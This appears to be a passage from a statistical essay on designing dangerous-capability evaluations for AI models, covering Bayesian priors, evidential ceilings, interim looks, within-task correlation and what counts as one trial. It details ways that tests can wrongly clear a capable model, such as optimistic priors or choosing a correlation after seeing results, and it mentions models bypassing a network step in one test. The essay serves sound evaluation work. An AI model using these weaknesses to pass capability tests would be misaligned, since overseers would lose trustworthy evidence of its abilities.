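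Suppose an older model failed all 100 of its attempts to break into a network. Starting from a uniform prior, those failures give a 99.4 per cent probability that its success rate was below 5 per cent. If evaluators use that result as the prior for a new model, and the new model succeeds once in ten attempts, the posterior probability that its rate is below 5 per cent is still 98 per cent. Without the old model's record, it would be 10 per cent. The evaluators would conclude that the new model lacks the capability, even though it had broken into a network, because the old model had failed.

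Capabilities do change abruptly from one model to the next, as GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy showed. A prior based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there would have strongly favored the wrong conclusion about Astra.

Evaluators can discount old results by counting each of the 100 old failures as a tenth of an attempt, in which case they need 48 failures from the new model instead of 58. They can also use a mixture prior, for example with 80 per cent of the weight on the old record and 20 per cent on a jump after which any success rate is equally likely. One success in ten attempts then gives a 79 per cent probability that the rate is below 5 per cent, which is too low for a clearance. However, the mixture gives much less protection if the new model happens to fail its first few attempts. Four straight failures raise the probability above 95 per cent, although a model with a 5 per cent success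 rate fails four times in a row 81 per cent of the time.

Basing the prior for a new model on the trend in earlier models' success rates is better in principle than pooling their results, because the trend reflects how fast the rates are changing. If three successive models succeed in 1, 4 and 16 of 1,000 attempts each, pooling the results gives a rate of 0.7 per cent, well below a 5 per cent threshold. Extending the fourfold growth gives 6.4 per cent for the next model, which is above the threshold. Three points are too few for a precise forecast, so the prior should be wide, but it should still be centred on the extrapolated rate.

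Results on related tasks can correct a prior in either direction. A predecessor's failures on a hard network deserve little weight if the new model solves every easier network that the predecessor failed on, and more weight if the new model still fails the easier ones. Evaluators need some judgement about which tasks are related, and they can formalize the connection with a hierarchical model.

The FDA also discusses *sceptical priors*, which make large benefits harder to establish, and suggests them where closely related drugs have repeatedly failed. In a capability test, however, the company claims that the model will fail, so a history of failure supports its claim instead of weakening it. A prior that is sceptical of that claim must be based on other evidence, such as the rate at which earlier "cannot do" findings have been overturned.

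Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, warn that companies may build in optimistic assumptions by choosing a favourable prior. They propose stating the prior clearly and letting reviewers see how much it influences the result. Lee describes a useful check on the prior, calculating the probability of a successful study before collecting any data. In Lee's example, a medical device passes if the data show that its rate of adverse events is below 12 per cent. A uniform prior gives a 5.8 per cent chance of passing. A prior worth 20 imaginary patients, one of whom has an adverse event, gives 77 per cent, and one worth 50 patients with a single event gives 99 per cent. Lee considers a prior too strong if it gives more than a 50 per cent chance of passing.

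The prior based on the 100 old failures fails this check badly. Evaluators who plan 20 new attempts and require a 95 per cent posterior probability will clear the model if it succeeds at most once. Under this prior, the probability of that result is already 97 per cent before the new attempts begin.

### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur asks how far one result can shift the odds when the testing budget is fixed, and calls the maximum the *evidential ceiling*. The analysis compares two exact rates of harmful output, an elevated rate pᵤ and an acceptable rate pₛ. For a test of n independent prompts with no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio is

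Λ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

Λ is a Bayes factor with the dangerous hypothesis in the numerator, so smaller values are stronger evidence of safety. The odds of danger after the test are the prior odds times Λ.

In the worked examples, pₛ is half of pᵤ, because a 50 per cent reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. Suppose a model answers 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, without a harmful response. If pᵤ is 0.1 per cent and pₛ is 0.05 per cent, Λ is 0.77. For someone who began with even odds, the probability that the higher rate is correct would fall only from 50 to 44 per cent.

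Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a required value τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]

When pᵤ is 1 per cent, halving the odds of danger takes 138 prompts and cutting them to a tenth takes 458. When pᵤ is 0.1 per cent, each number is about ten times as large. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if pᵤ is below roughly 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises looking for another kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Rescoring or regrouping the same answers can't raise this limit.

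Kaur extends the formula to red teams by replacing the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that a whole campaign of attacks succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. If q₁ is 90 per cent and q₀ is 10 per cent, a single failed campaign cuts the odds of danger to a ninth of their previous value. In the 0.1 per cent comparison, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to achieve the same reduction. But if q₀ is 85 per cent, a failed campaign cuts the odds only to two-thirds, because campaigns usually succeed against safe models too. Each campaign counts as one attempt, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last reply.

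These discouraging results depend on the choice to compare a rate with half that rate. Kaur's audit showed that such rates are hard to tell apart, and the comparison also has odd consequences. When the rates compared are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, one harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the *safer* hypothesis by about 7 to 1, since even the safer model should have produced two or three. The comparison makes sense if a developer claims to have halved the rate of harmful answers, but it is the wrong one for a claim that a model can't do something.

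If "safe" means a rate of zero, Λ becomes (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ. A tenfold shift at 1 per cent then takes 230 attempts, not 458. The 520 clean prompts at 0.1 per cent give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77, and a single success would rule out the safe hypothesis. A safe rate of one-tenth of pᵤ, which may be more realistic than zero, needs 255 attempts for the tenfold shift at 1 per cent. The choice of comparison therefore accounts for about half of the attempts that Kaur calculates. The main problem remains that the number of attempts grows in inverse proportion to the rate. At 0.01 per cent, a tenfold shift takes 23,025 attempts even when "safe" means zero.

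Kaur also makes the stronger claim that, when the question is whether a model can produce an output at all, a clean result gives a ratio of about 1 whatever the sample size. This is wrong if "capable" means succeeding at a fixed rate in the test as run. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.1 after 2,302 failures and keeps falling with further failures. The claim is right if "capable" includes success rates far below 1/n, or a model that could succeed only with a method the testers never tried. In the second case, the success rate in the test is zero whether or not the capability exists, so more attempts of the same kind add no evidence.

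### The cost of the two errors

A level such as 95 per cent is a convention, and a Bayesian analysis can replace it with a calculation. Let L be the cost of a false clearance divided by the cost of a needless delay. If evaluators clear the model, their expected loss is the probability that it is dangerous times the cost of a false clearance. If they hold it back, their expected loss is the probability that it is harmless times the cost of the delay. Clearing is the cheaper choice when the posterior odds of danger are no more than 1/L, which requires

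Λ ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds of danger)

Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a delay and who starts from even odds. The regulator therefore needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. When each rate is compared with half that rate, reaching this ratio takes 915 clean prompts for a rate of 1 per cent, 9,204 for 0.1 per cent and 92,097 for 0.01 per cent.

By the same rule, clearing a model with a 5 per cent probability of danger, as the 95 per cent criterion allows, makes sense only if a false clearance is at most 19 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, that ratio seems far too low. With a uniform prior and p0 at 5 per cent, the number of failures needed rises as follows.

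| Cost of a false clearance relative to a delay (L) | Posterior probability needed | Straight failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 95% | 58 |
| 100 | 99.01% | 89 |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | 134 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 179 |

People will disagree about L, but each tenfold increase in L adds only 45 attempts, so evaluators can often run enough attempts to satisfy the more worried party. But the prior odds enter the formula in the same way. If a developer persuades the evaluators that the odds of danger are a tenth of what they thought, that cancels a tenfold increase in L without any testing.

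The calculation assigns the same loss to clearing any dangerous model, but clearing one that succeeds half the time is worse than clearing one just over the threshold. Evaluators could instead make the loss increase with the success rate. The FDA's draft seems to allow this, since one of its options for judging a drug trial is to minimise the expected loss from wrong decisions.

### Whether interim looks need a correction

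Many Bayesians hold that it doesn't matter how often researchers look at the data. The posterior depends on the prior and the results, not on the researchers' plans for stopping. If 58 failures in 58 attempts give a 95 per cent probability that the success rate is below 5 per cent, that probability is the same whether the evaluators planned 58 attempts or checked after each one.

The opposing argument is that repeated checks make the procedure more likely to pass a dangerous model. Suppose evaluators start with a uniform prior, update it after every attempt, and clear the model as soon as the posterior probability that its success rate is below 5 per cent reaches 95 per cent. A model with a success rate of exactly 5 per cent has a 5.1 per cent chance of passing at the earliest possible point, after 58 straight failures. If the evaluators allow up to 152 attempts, its chance of passing at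 some point rises to 11 per cent. Lee notes that with a fixed posterior threshold, more looks keep raising the error rate, as they do in an ordinary test.

Bayesians and their critics use different error rates. According to the FDA's draft, a false positive in the Bayesian sense is conditional on a positive conclusion, while the conventional error rate is conditional on the treatment having no effect. In a capability test, the Bayesian rate is the share of cleared models that are dangerous, while the critics' rate is the share of dangerous models that are cleared. If the success rates of tested models really were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, no more than 5 per cent of cleared models would be dangerous, however often the evaluators checked the results. That share could be much higher if most tested models were close to the threshold, so the Bayesian rate is only as reliable as the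 prior.

Bayes factors are less affected by repeated looks at the data. Pawel and Held note that when a hypothesis specifies one exact value, the chance of strong misleading evidence against it has a fixed limit, as in the sequential probability ratio test. But when "present" covers a range of success rates, the limit applies only to the average over those rates. Suppose evaluators clear a model when the Bayes factor for "never" against "any rate from 0 to 100 per cent" reaches 20, which takes 19 failures with no successes. Averaged over all rates, a model with the capability passes exactly 5 per cent of the time, but a model with a 5 per cent success rate passes 38 per cent of the time.

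Early looks at the data can also mislead by chance. Pawel and Held show a simulated study in which a real effect exists. The Bayes factor favours "no effect" by more than 3 to 1 after about 20 observations, but favours an effect by more than 10 to 1 after about 50. Researchers who stopped at the first threshold would have wrongly concluded that there was no effect.

Regulators have moved towards a compromise. An international guideline in force since 1998 permits Bayesian methods when their rationale and robustness are clear, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The FDA's 2026 draft, which isn't binding, lets companies set the posterior threshold so that the conventional error rate stays at a chosen level, typically 2.5 per cent, across all looks at the data. It recommends this mainly for designs whose priors don't include outside information. When the prior does include such information,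 the company and the regulator can agree to judge the design by its posterior probabilities instead. Gelman and colleagues call this a major break from the past but see the logic in it, because if earlier evidence already suggests that a drug works, an error rate that assumes no effect describes a situation nobody believes in. The blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) says, as a first reaction, that calibrating a Bayesian design by conventional error rates "does not sound encouraging". It cites an example by the statistician Frank Harrell of a trial in which mixing Bayesian and conventional reasoning leads to a mess.

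For dangerous capabilities, the conventional error rate seems worth keeping even when the prior is informative, because it is calculated for a model just over the threshold, which is the case evaluators worry about. The FDA's exception also depends on a regulator who has examined and accepted the prior, and a developer testing its own model may have no one in that role.

### Simulating the error rates before the test

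Evaluators can use simulations to find out beforehand how often a Bayesian rule would go wrong. They pick a true success rate, generate thousands of simulated sets of results, apply the rule to each set and count how often it clears the model. Lee reports that companies typically run 10,000 or 100,000 simulations for a regulator. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) interprets the FDA's central message as a demand for this kind of advance evaluation, along with explicit success criteria and well-chosen priors.

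In Lee's device trial, as in a capability test, the company must show that a bad outcome is rarer than a threshold. The device passes if there is a posterior probability of more than 97.5 per cent that its adverse-event rate is below 12 per cent. Lee simulated three priors: a uniform one, an optimistic one centred near 5 per cent and a pessimistic one centred near 15 per cent.

| Prior | Patients | Passes if the true rate is 12% | Passes if the true rate is 5% |
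|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 1.5% | 62% |
| Optimistic | 100 | 7.6% | 88% |
| Pessimistic | 100 | 1.6% | 62% |
| Uniform | 200 | 1.6% | 92% |
| Optimistic | 200 | 4.7% | 98% |
| Pessimistic | 200 | 1.6% | 92% |

With 100 patients, a device at the threshold is five times as likely to pass under the optimistic prior as under the uniform prior, because the optimistic prior in effect allows seven adverse events instead of five. The prior's influence shrinks slowly as data accumulate. In Lee's simulations, the error rates under the three priors converged at about 2.5 per cent only with 25,000 patients or more, a sample size that few capability tests could approach.

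Simulation also shows how to add a look without raising the error rate. Lee converts a 150-patient trial into a two-stage one with up to 162 patients, requiring a posterior probability of 99.6 per cent at the first look and 97.8 per cent at the second. With the first look halfway through, the error rate is 2.3 per cent, the same as in the one-stage design. A device with a 5 per cent rate passes 89 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent in the one-stage design, and its trial uses 145 patients on average.

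These simulations can be slow for complicated trials, because a computer may have to approximate a posterior at every interim look in every simulated trial. He and Yu (2026), in *adabay*, identify this computing time as the main obstacle to wider use of Bayesian designs with interim looks, and offer software that runs four to five orders of magnitude faster than one existing package. The obstacle does not apply to a capability test with independent yes-or-no attempts, because the binomial formula gives exact error rates in moments.

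The true rates chosen for simulation matter as much as the number of simulations. The FDA's draft distinguishes the *analysis prior*, used to interpret the results, from the *design prior*, used to generate simulated data. It recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones. If evaluators generate data from the same optimistic prior they use for analysis, the design will look excellent. For a new AI model, at least one design prior should assume that capabilities have increased sharply.

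The rule that uses the prior from 100 old failures and allows at most one success in 20 new attempts does badly on this test. A model with a 10 per cent success rate passes 39 per cent of the time, and one at the 5 per cent threshold passes 74 per cent of the time. Evaluators could keep the false-clearance risk at 5 per cent by raising the posterior probability they require to about 99.97 per cent, but a model would then need 59 straight failures to pass, the same number as without the old data. Lee describes the same trade-off in medicine, where outside information typically can't increase a trial's power if regulators require strict control of the error rate. An old model's failures can reduce the testing a new model needs only if evaluators accept a higher chance of clearing a dangerous one.

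## When tasks are not independent draws

The binomial formula treats every attempt as a fresh draw with the same chance of success. Capability tests rarely fit that description. Evaluators usually write or collect a few dozen tasks and run the model at each one many times, which departs from the formula in three ways:

- Attempts at the same task tend to end alike, because some tasks are within the model's reach and others are not.
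- Tasks come in families, such as a group of simulated networks that an intruder can enter with the same kind of stolen password.
- People wrote or picked the tasks. Nobody drew them at random from a defined population of dangerous tasks.

Running the same tasks more often does not solve any of these problems. If a model fails 300 times on a set of 20 tasks, that is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability than if it fails once on each of 300 tasks.

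### Why attempts at the same task end alike

Suppose a model always breaks into half of a set of networks and never breaks into the other half. Its average success rate is 50 per cent, but ten attempts at any one network give either ten successes or ten failures. The *within-task correlation*, ρ, measures this likeness on a scale from 0 to 1:

ρ = (variance of the tasks' success rates) / [s · (1 − s)]

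where s is the average success rate over all tasks. In this example ρ is 1. If the model instead had a 50 per cent chance at every network, ρ would be 0.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, estimated ρ at 0.41 to 0.61 from published logs in which two Llama 3 models attempted each of a set of maths problems 10,000 times. They also examined a log in which a smaller model attempted 500 problems 256 times each, in five sessions. The success rate on each problem hardly changed between sessions, and the correlation due to the session was about 0.0007. So attempts at the same problem had similar results because the problems differed in difficulty, not because one run affected the next.

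Agents that use tools show a similar range. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates of ρ from 0.30 to 0.77, mostly with 64 runs per question, on two question sets, GAIA (research questions that may need several tools) and FRAMES (questions that need facts from several documents). The lowest estimate came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, where it succeeded only 6.6 per cent of the time. This case is the most like a test of a dangerous capability that the model mostly lacks, but the estimate is rough because the level has only 26 questions.

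Runs can also affect each other through the equipment. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, warns that server faults and rate limits may make repeated outputs alike, in which case error bars that assume independence are too narrow. Agent tests have more equipment that can fail than maths tests do. If one broken tool spoils a whole afternoon's runs, those failures count as a single failure.

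### What 300 failures rule out

If a model fails all 15 attempts at each of 20 tasks and ρ is 0.3, the results support several upper limits at 95 per cent confidence, because they bear on several claims.

| Claim about the model | Upper limit | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on these 20 tasks | 1.0% | Repeated attempts at a task are independent |
| Success rate on whichever of these tasks it does best | 18% | The same |
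| Average success rate on similar tasks, from a beta-binomial model | 2.9% | Tasks drawn at random; ρ = 0.3; success rates follow a beta distribution |
| Average success rate on similar tasks, from the effective sample size | 5% | Tasks drawn at random; ρ = 0.3; a rough approximation |
| Share of similar tasks that it could ever solve | 14% | Tasks drawn at random; 15 attempts would reveal any task it can solve |

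The 1.0 per cent figure comes from treating all 300 attempts as independent. This is correct for the average success rate over the listed tasks, but not for a claim about similar tasks in general. If that average were 1 per cent, the model would be most likely to fail all 300 attempts when every task had exactly that rate. If some tasks were easier and others harder, with the same average, the chance of at least one success would be higher. The figure doesn't account for the possibility that the tasks the model can solve aren't on the list.

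The limit for the model's best task is much higher because it makes only 15 attempts at each task. If its success rate on any one of the 20 tasks were 18 per cent or more, it would fail all 15 attempts at that task at most about 5 per cent of the time.

To make a claim about similar tasks, evaluators have to allow for the correlation. The quickest way is the *effective sample size*, which survey statisticians use when they interview several people from each household. With n attempts in total and m at each task,

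effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

Here the 300 attempts are worth 300 / 5.2, or about 58, independent ones, and 58 independent failures put an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the success rate. Bay and Yearick stress that any number of attempts at one task is worth at most 1/ρ independent attempts, which is 3.3 when ρ is 0.3. Twenty tasks can therefore never be worth more than 67 independent attempts.

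Kaur points out that this method is only a heuristic when evaluators put the result into an exact binomial limit. The effective sample size describes how precisely the attempts estimate an average, which is a different matter from how likely they are to produce no success at all. The better route is the *beta-binomial model*. It gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a = s(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − s)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The chance that m attempts at one task all fail is then

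[b / (a + b)] · [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] · … · [(b + m − 1) / (a + b + m − 1)]

If the average success rate is 2.9 per cent and ρ is 0.3, a task has an 86 per cent chance of producing no successes in 15 attempts, and 20 such tasks have a 5 per cent chance of producing none at all. The upper limit is therefore 2.9 per cent. The 300 attempts are as likely to produce at least one success as about 102 independent attempts. That is more than the effective sample size, so this limit is lower than the one calculated from that size.

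If the average success rate were at the limit of 2.9 per cent, the model's success rate would be under 1 per cent on about 79 per cent of tasks and above 10 per cent on about 8 per cent of them. An attacker who knew which tasks were in the second group could choose those and succeed more often than the average suggests.

The 14 per cent comes from ignoring the repeats and counting 20 failed tasks. If the model could solve 14 per cent of similar tasks, a random sample of 20 would contain no task it could solve 5 per cent of the time. The 14 per cent is also an upper bound on the average success rate on similar tasks for any ρ, because the worst case is a model that always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

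Fifteen attempts reliably reveal only the tasks that the model solves fairly often, not every task it could ever solve. For tasks that it solves at least 20 per cent of the time, the upper limit on their share stays close to 14 per cent. The limit rises to 26 per cent for tasks that it solves 5 per cent of the time, and to 99 per cent for tasks that it solves 1 per cent of the time, because 15 attempts usually miss those.

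### A clean record cannot supply its own correlation

Evaluators normally estimate ρ from the test itself, by comparing how much results vary between tasks and within them. When all 300 attempts fail, results don't vary between or within tasks, and the usual estimate becomes zero divided by zero. Evaluators then have to estimate ρ from other results, perhaps those of a stronger model on the same tasks or the same model on easier ones.

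| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Limit from it | Beta-binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 125 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 58 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 7.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.77 | 25 | 11% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% | 14% |

Across the values of ρ that Mustahsan and colleagues measured, the beta-binomial limit ranges from 2.9 to 7.9 per cent, so the same 300 failures would clear the model against a 5 per cent threshold at the low end but not at the high end. A developer that chooses ρ after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the model passes. Borrowed estimates of ρ can also be wrong because the pilot was small. GPT-4o's estimated ρ on GAIA's hardest level fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64, because with only two runs much of the chance variation is mistaken for differences between questions. This error is on the safe side, since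 overestimating ρ raises the limit and makes the model harder to clear.

The shape of the distribution is a further assumption. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if success rates follow a beta distribution, the chance of having seen no success falls only slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. In the example, running each of the 20 tasks 150 times instead of 15 would lower the limit only from 2.9 to 1.5 per cent. Real tasks may not follow a beta distribution. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted one to success rates that were spread evenly, and the fit put too many tasks near zero.

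Much of the gain from the better statistical model can disappear if success rates are distributed differently across tasks. Suppose the AI model has no chance at most tasks and about a one-in-three chance at the rest, with ρ still at 0.3. The 300 failures then give an upper limit of 4.6 per cent on its average success rate, not 2.9. The cruder limit of 5 per cent covers both cases. That seems a decent reason to quote it when the distribution is unknown, though it may not cover every distribution.

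### Long tasks are few

The number of tasks matters most where tasks are expensive to build. METR's suite for measuring how long a task models can complete has 228 tasks, and only five of them take a skilled human 16 hours or longer. If a model failed all 228, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it would solve at most 1.3 per cent of similar tasks. For very long tasks, only five of those failures count directly, and the upper bound rises to 45 per cent. A hundred attempts at each of the five would not lower that bound.

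To bring the limit down to 5 per cent, METR would need 59 tasks of that length, and the model would have to fail all of them. The shortage of tasks matters less for showing that a model has a capability, since that takes only one success.

### What correlation does to an interim look

Correlation is most harmful early in a study, when the results come from few tasks. Simon's two-stage cancer design stops if none of the first nine patients responds. A model that succeeds in 25 per cent of attempts on average has a 7.5 per cent chance of failing nine in a row if each attempt is at a different, randomly drawn task. If ρ is 0.3, that chance rises to about 15 per cent when the nine attempts are split evenly across three tasks, and to 33 per cent when they are all at one task.

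The later attempts in such a run add very little evidence. After eight failures at a single task, the chance that this model succeeds on the ninth attempt is only 5.6 per cent, even though its average success rate is still 25 per cent, because by then the task is probably one it can't do. The betting argument behind e-values also fails, because a gambler who keeps betting on failure at a task the model has already failed several times has better than fair odds, so the winnings no longer carry the 1-in-20 guarantee.

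Repeating tasks also makes larger plans less reliable. The plan that clears a model with at most two successes in 124 attempts has a 5 per cent risk of clearing a model whose average success rate is exactly 5 per cent. If the evaluators make four attempts at each of 31 tasks, with ρ at 0.3, that risk rises to about 13 per cent. The chance of clearing a harmless model with a 1 per cent rate also falls, from 87 to 82 per cent, because its few successes now tend to fall on the same tasks.

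The error rates of a trial design carry over if evaluators draw each task at random from the population they want to make a claim about and have the model attempt it once. This holds however much the tasks vary in difficulty, because before a task is drawn, the chance of success on it is the population's average rate. The same reasoning applies in a clinical trial when doctors treat each patient once without knowing that patient's chance of responding. The rates also carry over if the claim concerns a single task and nothing in the set-up changes between attempts, as the result of 0.0007 suggests. They do not carry over in the common case where evaluators repeat a handful of tasks and draw a conclusion about a whole class of them.

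### Successes concentrate in a few tasks

Two related papers on repeated sampling show how much results can vary from task to task. They study harmful output rather than dangerous capability, but the statistical pattern is the same. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 225 risky prompts, first three times each and then up to 100 times. Failures included harmful, non-refusing and incoherent outputs. In the first round, 81.7 per cent of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three tries, while several failed every time.

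The worst of the four models produced unwanted outputs about 32 per cent of the time. If those outputs had been spread evenly over the prompts, 32 per cent of the prompts would have produced none in three tries, but about two-thirds did. By the beta-binomial formula, that implies a ρ above 0.9. ρ is this high partly because Broadwater ran this round at temperature zero, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so repeated answers are close to copies.

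More sampling then produced unwanted outputs on prompts that had looked clean, and the estimates for most prompts stabilised after 20 to 50 samples. The companion paper, which used the same method and models with a smaller set of prompts, found that for every model fewer prompts stayed clean under repeated sampling than in the three-try version. This fits the arithmetic, since a prompt that produces an unwanted output 10 per cent of the time stays clean through three tries 73 per cent of the time, but it is not independent confirmation.

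When the aim is to clear a model, the worse risk is that the test includes none of the few tasks the model can do. If a model can succeed on only 5 per cent of tasks, a random sample of 20 tasks has a 36 per cent chance of missing all of them, even if the model attempts each sampled task 50 times.

### What counts as one trial

A count of failures means little unless the evaluators say what they counted. The Claude 2 model card, for example, reports failures on 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur notes that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses. The card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted whenever any one of its five responses was worse than a fixed refusal, the four prompts could have produced 4 to 20 such responses, or 0.24 to 1.2 per cent of the total. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of its responses in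 one flagged case, which is within-task correlation.

Kaur argues that the rate per response is what matters for deployment, since users receive responses, not prompts. This is true for an ordinary user who asks once, but an attacker can send the same prompt five times and keep the best answer. The rate per prompt is therefore arguably a better measure of misuse risk. A developer could report both rates by adding one line.

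The unit matters even more when testers adapt. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, because the prompts within it are neither independent nor alike. To get a second trial, the testers must start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

Suppose one expert sends 1,000 prompts and none succeeds. Treating the prompts as 1,000 independent attempts appears to limit the success rate to 0.3 per cent, but treating them as one failed campaign leaves open any campaign success rate up to 95 per cent. Ten failed campaigns would lower that limit to 26 per cent, and 59 would lower it to 5 per cent. Few developers could find 59 experts, and experts who trained together or share a list of known tricks are not fully independent.

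The same rule applies to automated attackers. If a program saves what it learned from one run and uses it in the next, its runs form a single campaign. Likewise, an agent that tries forty exploits during one attack on a network has made one attempt.

### Families, and tasks that nobody drew at random

The effective sample size works for families in the same way as for repeated attempts. Kaur notes that authors often build prompt sets from a modest number of templates. In groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, the prompts carry only about 29 per cent as much information as the same number of independent prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts, which are enough to rule out a 1 per cent rate if they are independent, would then carry as much information as about 153 independent ones. Under a beta-binomial model, 520 clean answers would limit the rate to about 1.2 per cent,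 compared with 0.57 per cent if the prompts were independent.

Suppose the 20 tasks in the earlier example come from four families of five. If each family depends on one skill that the model either has or lacks, the 300 failures amount to four failed families. The model could still handle up to 53 per cent of families like these. That figure is probably too pessimistic in most cases, because tasks in a family do differ, but the only evidence about other families comes from these four.

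A harder problem is that these limits assume random draws, and no list of all dangerous tasks exists to draw from. Evaluators choose tasks that they can build, score and run safely. They may drop tasks that an older model already solved, which leaves a set that is harder than the full range, or keep tasks that suit their tools. The phrase "similar tasks" then covers only tasks chosen in the same way, and attackers choose theirs differently.

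Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the results for another set, unless something links the two. To see how much such sets can differ, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Nearly all users ask about ordinary things, so this doesn't show that the tests are far from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts to compare them with.

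### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to run the whole list once, in random order, before repeating any task, so that an early look covers as many tasks as possible. The nine failures at an interim look would then come from nine tasks, and the 7.5 per cent figure would apply if the tasks were a random sample. But shuffling doesn't add tasks. Three passes through 20 tasks give 60 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the risk of clearing a model at the 5 per cent threshold would be 4.6 per cent, but with ρ at 0.3 it is 10 per cent. The number of attempts per task then depends on cost.

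Evaluators can also sample tasks from every known family. For the smaller of the two studies, Broadwater took five prompts from each of 18 risk categories. This prevents the set from happening to contain only password attacks. But five tasks are too few to clear a category on its own, because a model that fails all five could still succeed on 45 per cent of the tasks in that category. Sampling by family also can't cover a family that nobody has thought of.

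*Clustered standard errors* widen the usual error bars when results within a group move together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. The method sums the deviations from the overall average within each group, so that with perfect correlation inside groups, each group counts as one observation. When every attempt fails, however, every score equals the average, and both the clustered and ordinary standard errors are zero. The clustered error therefore doesn't measure the uncertainty in the case that a clearance depends on. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues more generally that intervals of this kind fail in small evaluations, and instead uses a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group.

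Whether to cluster standard errors depends on the claim. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), written for economists, shows that clustered errors are right if the groups in the data are a sample from a larger number of groups, and can be much too large if the data already include every group that matters. If a model is tested on an operator's only four networks, clustered errors may be much too large for a claim about whether it can break into those networks, but they are right if a government wants to use the same results to make a claim about company networks in general.

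In a *hierarchical model*, each task has its own success rate, the rates in a family vary around a family average, and the family averages vary around an overall average. Results on one task therefore inform the estimates for related tasks, and more so when the data show that related tasks have similar success rates. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, provides software for this, intended for small evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. UK AISI's *HiBayES* announcement describes a trial on GAIA in which AI models tended to solve a task either always or never. A beta-binomial model fitted those results better than an ordinary binomial one.

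That supports using the beta-binomial when there are successes to fit. When there are no successes, using a hierarchical model adds no information about ρ, and the result depends on the prior for how much tasks and families vary. Evaluators who use one should show the result under several such priors. If the AI model is cleared under a prior with little variation between tasks but not under one with a lot, the analysis has not settled whether it lacks the capability.

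A more modest remedy is to make claims only about the listed tasks, which removes the need to imagine a population they were drawn from. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats a set of prompts as fixed, estimates a separate rate for each, and then summarises the rates by, for example, their average, their minimum or the number above a threshold. For a capability test, the number above a threshold is probably the most useful of these, because one task with a high rate can matter more than nineteen with a rate of zero.

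Priors also need care here, because a uniform prior that is harmless for one pooled rate becomes a strong assumption when evaluators repeat it for every task. Suppose they give each of the 20 tasks its own uniform prior. After 15 failures at every task, the expected average success rate is still 5.9 per cent, although the ordinary method puts its upper limit at 1.0 per cent. Each uniform prior adds one imagined success, and 20 imagined successes are a lot against 300 real failures.

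Evaluators can also report an upper limit for the worst family, which is useful when an attacker can choose the kind of task the model does best. Suppose there are four families of five tasks, and the model fails all 15 attempts at each task. The 75 failures per family give an upper limit of 3.9 per cent on the average success rate on the listed tasks, in every family at once. Like the earlier joint claim about five capabilities, this one needs no correction for multiple testing. It doesn't cover other tasks that an attacker might find within a family.

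### When dependence helps

Failure at one task sometimes implies failure at others. If a model must get past a login page before it can do anything else in a network, then 59 failures at the login page limit its success rate on the whole attack to 5 per cent. The evaluators need not run the later stages or assume that the stages are independent. If every network in a family has the same login page, the 59 failures apply to all of them, including networks that nobody has built yet, so the evaluators need not test each one. Correlation weakens a test when evaluators don't know its cause, because they can't tell how far it extends. If they have read the transcripts and know that one missing skill explains all the failures, they can say which other tasks need that skill.

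The inference holds only if the step is necessary, and an attacker may find a way around it, as models did through the misconfigured router on Zero Energy. Failure at an early step also shows little about skill at later ones, as AISI cautioned about Cooling Tower.

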